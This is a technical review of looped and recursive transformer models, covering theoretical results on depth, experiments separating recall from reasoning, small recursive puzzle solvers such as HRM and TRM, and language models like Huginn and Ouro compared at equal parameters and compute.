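Saunshi and colleagues also prove that small looped models can solve problems of this kind in few loops. Suppose a model reads a list of n shuffles of a deck of cards and has to find the single shuffle equivalent to applying them all in order. Applying them one at a time takes n steps. Because the grouping doesn't matter, the model can instead combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and finish after about log₂ n rounds, or 10 for a thousand shuffles. Every round applies the same operation to larger groups, so the same layer can do them all. The proof gives a one-layer transformer that needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops, though its width has to grow slowly with n. For p-hop induction, ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops are enough, which is seven for 32 hops, though the trained model in the table did it in six.

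Saunshi and colleagues also prove that looped transformers can simulate chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. For any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of working, they construct a looped one that reaches the same output in m loops without writing anything in between. They add m blank tokens to the input. In each loop, the block computes the token the original model would have written next and puts it in the next blank position, where the following loop can use it. A counter tracks the loop number so that the block doesn't overwrite earlier tokens.

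This simulation takes far more computation than the original model. With a KV cache, the original model passes each token through its layers once, while the looped model passes every token through its block m times. For a 1,000-token prompt and 100 steps of working, that is 110,000 passes instead of 1,100. Le and colleagues add that the construction also uses extra width, attention heads and blank positions, so the result can't be attributed to depth alone. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation. It runs the block L times for each token it writes and does one step of working per loop, which makes both the written working and the context window L times shorter. Each loop replaces one written step, so the number of passes through the block stays about the same.

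A looped transformer can also run arbitrary programs. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a nine-layer transformer by hand so that each loop carries out one instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or negative. Repeating this instruction is enough to express any computer program. The program and its memory sit in the input, so a longer program needs more input and usually more loops, but no more layers. With at most 13 layers, similar designs can invert a matrix or train a small neural network. Giannou and colleagues warn that their way of setting the weights has nothing in common with how developers train real models.

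A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long its input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place such transformers in TC⁰ when they don't use chain of thought. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Under standard conjectures, it excludes some kinds of state tracking (following a long series of changes, as with the shuffles) and checking whether a path connects two points in a network.

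Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with fixed weights can solve both problems for inputs of any length n if it loops about log₂ n times. For a network of n points, the model keeps a table of which pairs it has found to be connected. In each loop, it marks i and j as connected if the table already connects i to some point k and k to j. This doubles the length of the paths it can detect, so log₂ n loops cover the whole network. A model of fixed depth would stay in TC⁰ even with about log n steps of chain of thought, or if it were wider by any polynomial factor. Unlimited chain of thought would take it out of the class, since a transformer could then simulate any Turing machine. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer of logarithmic depth can't evaluate every logic circuit.

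Some of these constructions need impractical resources. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for networks of 128 points and 80 layers for networks of 2.1 billion. However, for a network of n points, their method also requires n³ blank tokens as workspace, or about two million for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

The proofs also suggest that sharing weights can require more compute. For state tracking, the looped construction needs eight more layer computations each time the input doubles in length, while a construction with distinct layers needs four. The looped construction needs more because its shared block has to compute which loop it is in. Merrill and Sabharwal do not prove that either figure is the lowest possible.

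One test of depth used ordinary transformers trained on a state-tracking task with shuffles of five objects. According to the fitted curves, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 310 shuffles, while one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024 can follow about 30. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, both have about 75 million parameters, so they need about the same compute per token. This is good evidence that depth matters more than width on such tasks, but none of the models shared weights, so it isn't evidence for loops.

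An ordinary model can reproduce any looped model of the same effective depth by repeating weights across its layers, so no theorem about what loops can compute could explain why the looped model would do better. Loops can save storage, and they let depth grow with the input. Any other advantage at equal compute has to come from how the models learn.

### Loss, recall and reasoning in language models

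To see whether the results carry over to ordinary text, Saunshi and colleagues trained several language models, including the two 24-layer-deep ones mentioned earlier. The full-size model had 24 distinct layers and about a billion parameters. They tested the models on four kinds of question. Closed-book questions require facts from memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The other two kinds were maths word problems and what they call reasoning primitives, such as giving the value of d after reading "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". The losses below are the natural logarithms of the perplexities they report, and the other columns show average scores.

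| Model | Loss (nats) | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 2.00 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 2.07 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle four run four times | 2.06 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 layers, run once | 2.31 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
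| 4 layers, run six times | 2.17 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The pattern is clearest in the four-layer models. Running the four layers six times instead of once closes 45% of the gap in loss to the full-size model, 52% of the gap on closed-book questions, 61% on open-book questions and 77% on maths problems. On the primitives, the looped model outperforms the full-size one. Looping therefore makes up for missing parameters much better in reasoning than in recall.

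The cases in which a looped model beats the full-size one are less convincing. On maths problems, the 12-layer model run twice leads by five points, but no other looped model leads by more than half a point, and one that repeats only the middle layers, as most recursive designs do, falls slightly behind. The primitives come in an easy form, where the model only has to look up a value, and a harder form like the example above, where it has to follow one link. Of these two forms, the 12-layer model run twice leads only on the easy one, averaging 80.0 against 71.8 for the full-size model. On the harder form it is slightly behind, with 22.5 against 23.3. A tendency towards careful lookup could explain this pattern just as well as an ability to take more steps.

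Saunshi and colleagues also got much of the benefit without sharing weights. They trained the full 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The model's loss hardly changed, but its maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4, higher than any looped model's, and its closed-book score rose from 11.2 to 12.5. Compute was the same with and without the penalty, and the gain came from making the layers similar rather than from having fewer parameters.

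### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues tested recall and reasoning separately in controlled experiments alongside their work on the Ouro models. To measure storage, they invented biographies for between 20,000 and 500,000 people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on these, showing each biography 1,000 times. The models memorised about two bits of information per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could store the biographies of roughly 350,000 such people.

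The result makes sense because a loop adds no weights to store facts in. It also limits the argument for depth over parameters, since a model that needs to know more facts needs either more parameters or an outside source to look them up in.

Zhu and colleagues used nested arithmetic modulo 23 to measure how well models combine what they know. The model must learn the results of adding, subtracting and multiplying pairs of numbers, then evaluate an expression with many operations without writing out intermediate steps.

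| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

Here some looped models beat an ordinary model at equal compute, and by a wide margin on the longest expressions. These are the best results from three runs, so the 12-layer model's drop to 34.8% could reflect a training difficulty that another recipe would fix.

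In a second test of combination, models learned facts about the relations between 500 invented people and answered questions with three links. A two-link version would be "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Models with more loops needed fewer example questions to learn the task. A model with four loops also beat an ordinary model with the same compute. Zhu and colleagues caution, however, that the ordinary model did no better than a much shallower one in some runs, perhaps because they hadn't tuned it enough.

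Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined the internal vectors of looped models as they answered such questions. The people along the chain became readable from these vectors in the right order as the loops went on. When the researchers replaced the part of a vector that represented one person with the part for another, the later links and the final answer changed to match. When they took the replacement from a question that reached the same person by a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. So the model looks up one fact and uses it to find the next, which gives a concrete reason why more loops help in combining facts.

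The evidence from real exam questions is weaker. Zhu and colleagues compared one of their Ouro models after one loop and after four on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose by 156% in elementary mathematics and 143% in formal logic, but by only 8% in questions about global facts. They take this as support for the distinction between storing facts and combining them. Their full results fit that distinction less well, since high-school geography improved from 44% to 82% and high-school mathematics only from 30% to 48%. The model was also trained to use four loops, so part of the gain may come from running all four instead of stopping it early.

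*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in preliminary experiments. Loops improved mathematical reasoning but did little for common-sense questions that depend on world knowledge. Memory banks, which are extra parameters for storing information, showed promise in narrowing that gap. It is an open question whether the split persists in models with many billions of parameters, which can already store a great deal.

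### Whether training finds the solution

An existence proof shows that some set of weights solves a problem, but training may not find those weights, or may need an impractical amount of compute to do so. Le and colleagues discuss two proofs that a looped model can learn a step-by-step method through training. Both proofs assume idealised data and simplified models with linear attention, so they don't cover practical transformers. Even simple tasks can take a lot of training. Saunshi and colleagues used 200 million sums to teach their models addition.

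*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on the training recipe. Its models read the links of a 16-point circle in scrambled order and have to say which point lies a given number of steps from the start. The paper compares a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model, which has eight times the parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model solved the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At 0.0003, the ordinary model succeeded in four runs out of five, and at 0.0001 each model succeeded only once. The ordinary model could therefore represent a solution. Looping made the solution easier to find and training less sensitive to the learning rate, but careful tuning removed most of the difference.

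Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary deep model has to learn the same procedure separately in many layers, while a looped model learns it only once. Shared weights leave fewer possible functions to search through, so training may need fewer examples. Sesodia and colleagues found signs of this inside their models. The looped model moved through the intermediate points gradually over its loops, while the ordinary model, when it succeeded, showed no trace of them until its last few layers.

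This advantage shrinks on harder versions of the task. On a 32-point circle, the ordinary model never got beyond one step in three runs. The looped model reached six steps in one run and at most one in the others, although it had enough depth for more. Running extra loops after training is also unreliable, even though the theorems about growing depth depend on it. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), looped models solved problems longer than those in training. But at extreme lengths, their internal states degraded and small errors built up, because the models had learned little about how to correct them.

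Training on ordinary text may make such procedures even harder to learn. Zhou and Lu point out that next-token prediction gives a model feedback on the tokens it writes but not on the steps between them. The more steps a model moves into its loops, the less feedback its reasoning gets. They conjecture that pretraining alone may not be enough to teach a model to reason this way.

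## Very small recursive models on puzzles

Puzzles with known solutions avoid part of this feedback problem, because a trainer can grade the model's answer after every few loops. In 2025, two small recursive networks trained this way beat language models thousands of times their size on several kinds of hard puzzle. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million parameters. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose best versions have 5 to 7 million parameters.

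Both papers use the same puzzles, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles, which are so hard that a good conventional solving program backtracks about 22 times per puzzle. In Maze-Hard, the model must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, with 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. Each task in ARC-AGI has two or three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex rules than ARC-AGI-1.

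### How HRM and TRM work

HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each a four-layer transformer with its own set of vectors. The fast module updates its vectors twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's vectors, and then the slow module updates its vectors once. After two of these cycles, an output layer produces an answer from the slow module's vectors. The trainer compares the answer with the solution, adjusts the weights, and starts another round from the last round's vectors. Wang and colleagues call this repeated comparison deep supervision. With up to 16 rounds, the effective depth reaches 384 layers.

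HRM's backward pass covers only the last update of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the vectors have settled at a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the vectors are unlikely to have settled after only four updates.

TRM uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Jolicoeur-Martineau also gives a simpler account of why there are two sets of vectors: one (y) holds the current answer and the other (z) holds the working. If x is the puzzle and f the network, each cycle is

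z ← f(x, y, z), six times; then y ← f(y, z), once

Each round has three cycles of seven updates, and each update runs two layers, so a round takes 42 layer computations and 16 rounds take 672. The backward pass covers all seven updates of the last cycle. Using HRM's shorter backward pass instead cut accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.4% to 56.5%.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
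|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary transformer trained on the puzzles | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (best version for each puzzle) | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

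Grok 4 was already well ahead of both small models on ARC-AGI. The comparison with language models is also uneven, because nobody had trained those models specifically on these puzzles. The ordinary transformer in the table is a better baseline because it had the same training examples and number of parameters as HRM. But it ran its eight layers only once, so HRM used far more compute per puzzle.

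Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because a small network overfits less, though she says she has no theory to support this. A version of TRM with four layers and half as many updates of z used slightly more compute and twice the parameters, but scored only 79.5% on Sudoku. This fits her explanation, but overfitting can't account for the whole gap between looped and ordinary models. When Wang and colleagues trained on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles instead of 1,000, the ordinary transformer still reached only 16.9%, while HRM scored nearly 100%. Making the ordinary transformer deeper helped up to a point, but making it wider didn't.

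### Recursion, repeated supervision and memorised tasks

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI competitions, reports that HRM scores 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing HRM's fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score on the public tasks by only about five points. The number of rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds in training. A model trained with 16 rounds but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

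Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that deep supervision drives HRM's performance and that the recursion within each round adds little. But the rounds are also loops, since each one applies the same weights to the previous round's vectors, so the "ordinary" transformer in ARC Prize's test was recursive too. The result is good evidence that HRM doesn't need its two-speed design, but it can't separate the effect of looping from the effect of grading every loop.

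Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, come closer to separating them. Their model has a pool of two layers and picks one at random for each step. On Maze-Hard they graded only the final answer, and the model still reached 82.9% with the 16 steps used in training and 87.1% with 24. So loops can work without deep supervision. On Sudoku-Extreme, however, the model needed repeated grading to avoid memorising its training puzzles. It then scored 87.2%, almost the same as their own run of TRM, which suggests that the exact order of the updates matters little.

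Loops seem to matter most on puzzles that require a long search. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained a model without recursion alongside several recursive ones. It scored 18.3% on Sudoku and 8.0% on mazes, while their best recursive model scored 98.4% and 84.7%. The gap was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, at 33.5% to 59.5%. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a released version of TRM scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra computation at test time hardly helps on ARC-AGI. They attribute this to ARC-AGI's rules needing only a few transformations.

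Much of HRM and TRM's score on ARC-AGI comes from how the researchers handle the data. They turn each demonstration into a separate training example, including those from the evaluation tasks, but keep the test answers hidden. A person or a language model would instead see a task's demonstrations together with the test grid. Each task has an identifier with a learned vector, which is the network's only information about which rule to apply. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM blank or wrong identifiers, its score fell from 40% to zero. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally. HRM therefore got most of its ability from training on those particular tasks, and it would need further training before it could attempt a new one.

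The identifiers also complicate the claim that these models store very little. The researchers make about 1,000 versions of each ARC-AGI task by recolouring, rotating and shifting the grids, and each version has its own vector of 512 numbers. For the 960 tasks used with ARC-AGI-1, that is up to 490 million numbers, about 70 times TRM's quoted 7 million parameters. The quoted figure can't include these vectors, because TRM's two layers alone have about 6.3 million parameters by the usual formula. Sudoku and the mazes don't have this problem, since all puzzles of one kind share a single vector.

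Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM scored 40% when its answers to all 1,000 versions of each puzzle were put to a vote at test time, compared with 29.25% for one attempt on the original grid. ARC Prize found that voting mattered less for HRM, and that training with 300 versions worked nearly as well as training with 1,000.

Extra versions of a puzzle can also do harm. In TRM's maze data, rotating a maze also rotated its reference path. But when a maze has several equally short paths, only one counts as correct, and after rotation the reference path may no longer be that one. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) fixed this, and TRM reached 94.5%, nine points above its published score.

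### Later models and very long runs

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, argue that TRM has trouble with long runs because each update replaces the previous vectors completely, so a bad update can erase a correct solution. In one of their tests, TRM's accuracy on Sudoku peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer computations and had fallen to 58.1% by 1,872. Their own model, InfiLoop, carries forward a running average:

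hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Here h is the vector passed to the next loop, z is the block's new output, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the new output to accept. The value of γ depends on a score that the model learns to assign to each output. On average, γ is about 0.4 while the model is searching for a solution. It jumps to 0.91 at the update that completes the puzzle, although the score was not trained to recognise correct solutions.

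InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 layer computations, but only slightly. On a sample of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles it scored 90.9% at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960. The last increase in depth used nearly seven times the computation and raised the score by a third of a percentage point. The headline score of 97.9% is for the complete system and doesn't come from this depth test. A retrained TRM reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers in the same test, so long runs don't always hurt TRM either.

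The gains are larger at smaller depths. Glass and colleagues raised their model's Sudoku score from 85.1% with 8 rounds to 96.7% with 64, and *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) reports a rise from 74.5% with 8 steps to 97.9% with 128.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |
| Random Recursive Model | 5–7 million | 89.2% | 87.1% | 47.4% | – |
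| Glass and colleagues | 5–7 million | 92.1% | 94.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 84.7% | 59.5% | 11.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Glass and colleagues used the corrected maze data, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained on the full Sudoku training set instead of 1,000 puzzles.

All the ARC-AGI scores in this table are below Grok 4's from 2025, and Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a system built around Grok 4 that reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. On Sudoku and mazes, the small models still lead at least one newer language model. Shakhvalieva and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0% on both. It also scored 0% on filling in the missing operators in a short sum, which has at most 16,384 possible answers. The zeros may therefore partly reflect how the researchers posed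 the puzzles.

Tiny looped models use a lot of compute for their size but little in absolute terms. Li and colleagues calculate that InfiLoop needs 0.34 trillion FLOPs per puzzle at its training depth and 17 trillion at 24,960 layers. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, at two FLOPs per parameter per token, could process only about 20 tokens with the smaller amount and about 1,060 with the larger. On these puzzles, a small specialised network can therefore use less storage and compute than a language model that writes out its reasoning. That advantage comes from specialisation as well as looping, and a general model would lose much of it.

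### Whether puzzle results transfer to general models

Wang and colleagues present HRM as a step towards "general-purpose reasoning systems". The best evidence for this view is that the Sudoku networks can store very little. At the two bits per parameter that Zhu and colleagues measured for memorised facts, TRM's 5 million parameters could hold about 1.25 megabytes, which is evidently enough for a procedure that solves very hard Sudokus. Shakhvalieva and colleagues doubled the number of layers in their shared block and also tried making it wider, without consistent gains. If other kinds of reasoning also need so little space, most of a large language model's parameters may be there to store knowledge, and a much smaller looped model with access to an outside source of facts might reason just as well.

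But Sudoku has a few fixed rules, and each of these networks learns only one family of puzzles. The best design also differs between families. The version of TRM that scores 87.4% on Sudoku has no attention step, and it solves none of the mazes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues use the same basic design throughout but train a separate model for each of six domains, so their results don't show how many skills one small network could learn.

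The networks can also fail when a problem changes only slightly. In the missing-operator task, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained models on sums with results of up to 101. TRM solved 98.8% of new problems in that range but only 36.2% of those with results from 102 to 201. Their own model dropped less, from 96.3% to 71.2%, but this depended on how they trained it. One version that differed only in which loops the backward pass covered solved 99.6% of the problems in the familiar range and 17.9% of those with larger results. Because their accuracy falls on larger numbers, these networks have not yet learned general arithmetic, let alone general reasoning.

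Training on text is also harder. A Sudoku has one solution, so a trainer can grade every cell after every round, and swapping digits turns 1,000 puzzles into a million without changing the rules. There is no equally easy way to multiply text examples, and most questions have many acceptable answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that TRM can give only one answer to a given input and would have to become a generative model to handle questions with several.

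The closest thing to a test of whether these results transfer to language comes from language models trained on very little text. Gülbahar and colleagues designed their models to add computation without adding parameters when data are scarce, and they regard HRM and TRM as examples of the same principle. After training on 100 million words, their recursive model with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary one with 1.22 billion on a test of grammar. It did worse on a test of everyday concepts and on predicting the last word of a passage. This suggests that recursion can help with language tasks that depend on a compact set of rules, but that it doesn't replace stored knowledge.

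Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest a more modest role for small recursive networks, as tools that a language model calls for narrow problems. The language model would still need its parameters for everything else.

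## Language models compared at equal parameter count, and what their loops cost to run

Other researchers have put the loops inside the language model itself. As in the earlier comparisons, their models beat ordinary models at equal parameter count, sometimes by a wide margin, but usually do slightly worse in controlled tests at equal compute. Running the loops can also use up much of the memory that sharing weights saves.

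### Huginn

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, a looped block of four layers and two closing layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging 32, so that users could choose the number when running the model. At 32 loops, a token passes through 132 layers.

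Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same data, and compared it with Huginn after 180 billion tokens. Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the ordinary model scored 2.2%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the scores were 48.8% and 37.3%. These figures only partly support the researchers' claim that Huginn's advantage is greatest on harder tasks, because it led by seven points on SciQ, which they regard as straightforward recall, but by only two on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions on which neither model did much better than guessing.

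The ordinary model was trained with far less compute. Although Huginn's backward pass covered only the last eight loops, Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as many FLOPs as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. That is roughly nine times the compute its ordinary counterpart needed for the same tokens. Their results include an early version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, also trained on 800 billion tokens, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute.

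| Model | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K, with written steps | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 31.4 | 65.2 | 34.6 | 12.6 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 2, after 800 billion tokens | 32 billion | 59.5 | 79.9 | 32.4 | 5.7 | 17.7 |

Huginn is slightly ahead on grade-school maths, further ahead on competition maths (MATH) and programming (HumanEval), and far behind on broad knowledge (MMLU). Saunshi and colleagues found the same division between reasoning and recall in smaller models. However, the two models were trained on different text, so Huginn's lead in maths and code may come partly from its data.

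### Ouro

The claim that a looped model can match an ordinary one two or three times its size comes mainly from Ouro. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn used. They started with a 24-layer model and eight loops, but the loss kept spiking, so after 3 trillion tokens they reduced the loops to four. They also made a second, 48-layer model at that point by duplicating the 24 layers. The finished models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and each loops through its whole stack of layers.

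The table compares them with Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The training compute estimate uses the formula 6ND and counts every loop, including the eight used at first. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 74.4 |
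| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | 58.4 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 74.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 72.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 46.3 |

Across the 12 benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues report, Ouro-2.6B beats the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on six and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on nine. Ouro-1.4B beats the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only four, so describing the two as equal overstates Ouro-1.4B's results. Among the versions that write out their reasoning, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a point ahead of Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but scores 50.3% to Qwen3-8B's 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

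Ouro-2.6B loops four times, so it does as much arithmetic per token as a 10.4-billion-parameter model. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly the same figure. Ouro-2.6B therefore uses about 30% more compute per token than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that it roughly ties with, and a little less than the Gemma model it mostly beats. By the paper's figures, Huginn at 32 loops uses as much compute as an ordinary model with 53 billion parameters.

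Ouro appears to have an advantage in training compute. Training the 2.6-billion-parameter model took less than a third of the FLOPs used for Qwen3-8B and about 60% of those used for the larger Gemma. If the loops were the only difference between the models, this would be strong evidence that loops save compute.

But Qwen3-8B is a poor baseline for comparing compute, because Alibaba trained it on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal 20 or so. With the constants that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model with 56 billion parameters would reach the same loss after 560 billion tokens, using about a ninth of the compute. The exact ratio is unreliable because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit those constants. Even so, a looped model could easily use less compute than Qwen3-8B without being more efficient than an ordinary model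 with a better balance of parameters and training tokens.

The training data also differed in content. Zhu and colleagues used only public datasets and raised the share of maths and code in the later stages. Their last stage of 300 billion tokens included 90 billion from question-and-answer collections, many with worked solutions. They removed material that overlapped with the main benchmarks, but training on similar questions would still raise scores on GSM8K and BBH. They did not train an ordinary model on the same data at this scale, so the table can't separate the effect of the loops from that of the data.

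Some of the baseline scores also look odd. The smallest Gemma 3, with a billion parameters, scored 41% on MATH500, which consists of competition problems, and 2% on the much easier GSM8K. A real difference in ability is unlikely to explain that gap. Ouro's most striking lead, 90.9% for the larger model against 62.3% for Qwen3-8B, is also on MATH500, so it deserves less weight than the other results.

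### Controlled comparisons

Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner, smaller test, training looped and ordinary models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens. Each ordinary model had one distinct layer for every layer computation in its looped counterpart, so the two did about the same amount of arithmetic. The ordinary models scored higher in every case, by 1.5 to 2.3 points on average against two loops and 2.5 to 3.9 points against four. The gap with four loops narrowed as the models grew, which suggests that sharing weights lowers scores less in larger models, though 20 billion tokens is very little training for models of that size.

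Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained on more data and included both kinds of baseline. Their largest looped model has one opening layer, a two-layer block that runs five times and one closing layer. They compared it with two ordinary models, one with the same four layers and one with 12 distinct layers, and trained all three on 344 billion tokens.

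| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Training compute (FLOPs) | Average of seven tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, run once | 1× | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 51.1 | 7.2 |
| Four layers, middle two run five times | 1× | 1.27 × 10²² | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Twelve distinct layers | 3× | 1.23 × 10²² | 61.5 | 48.8 |

Looping raises a model's GSM8K score from 7% to 48% without adding parameters. An ordinary model that uses the same compute on distinct layers scores a point higher, so nearly all of the 41-point gain comes from the extra computation and depth. Looping achieves nearly the same score with a third of the weights.

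The four-layer model is also a weak baseline. With 1.6 billion parameters in four layers, it is far wider and shallower than a developer would normally make it; Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers before any looping. An ordinary model can be made deeper without adding parameters if it is also made narrower. A comparison with such a model would show how much of the equal-parameter gain requires loops, and the gain would probably be smaller.

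### Where the gains stop

Each model improves with more loops, up to roughly the number used in training. The table gives HellaSwag scores for Huginn, MMLU for Ouro-1.4B and OlympiadBench for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

| Loops | Huginn | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | – | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | – | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 6 | – | 65.8 | 69.2 |
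| 8 | 58.5 | 64.5 | 39.3 |
| 16 | 64.7 | – | – |
| 32 | 65.2 | – | – |

Huginn's scores level off as it runs more loops. Doubling the loops from 16 to 32 adds half a point on HellaSwag and almost nothing on MMLU. Geiping and colleagues found that scores follow an S-shaped curve on every task and level off after more loops on harder ones. Ouro gets most of its gain from the second loop, and its scores fall after the fourth. The decline is mild when the model only has to choose between answers and severe when it writes a long solution, perhaps because small errors build up from one token to the next. It is therefore hard for developers to keep improving a trained model by adding loops.

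### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have started from an ordinary pretrained model. In 2024, Bae and colleagues created Relaxed Recursive Transformers by making a pretrained model repeat a shared set of layers two or three times, with small corrections to the weights for each loop. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models needed the corrections to recover the original model's performance and got worse with extra loops. In 2025, Bae and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Recursions, which lets the number of loops differ between tokens.

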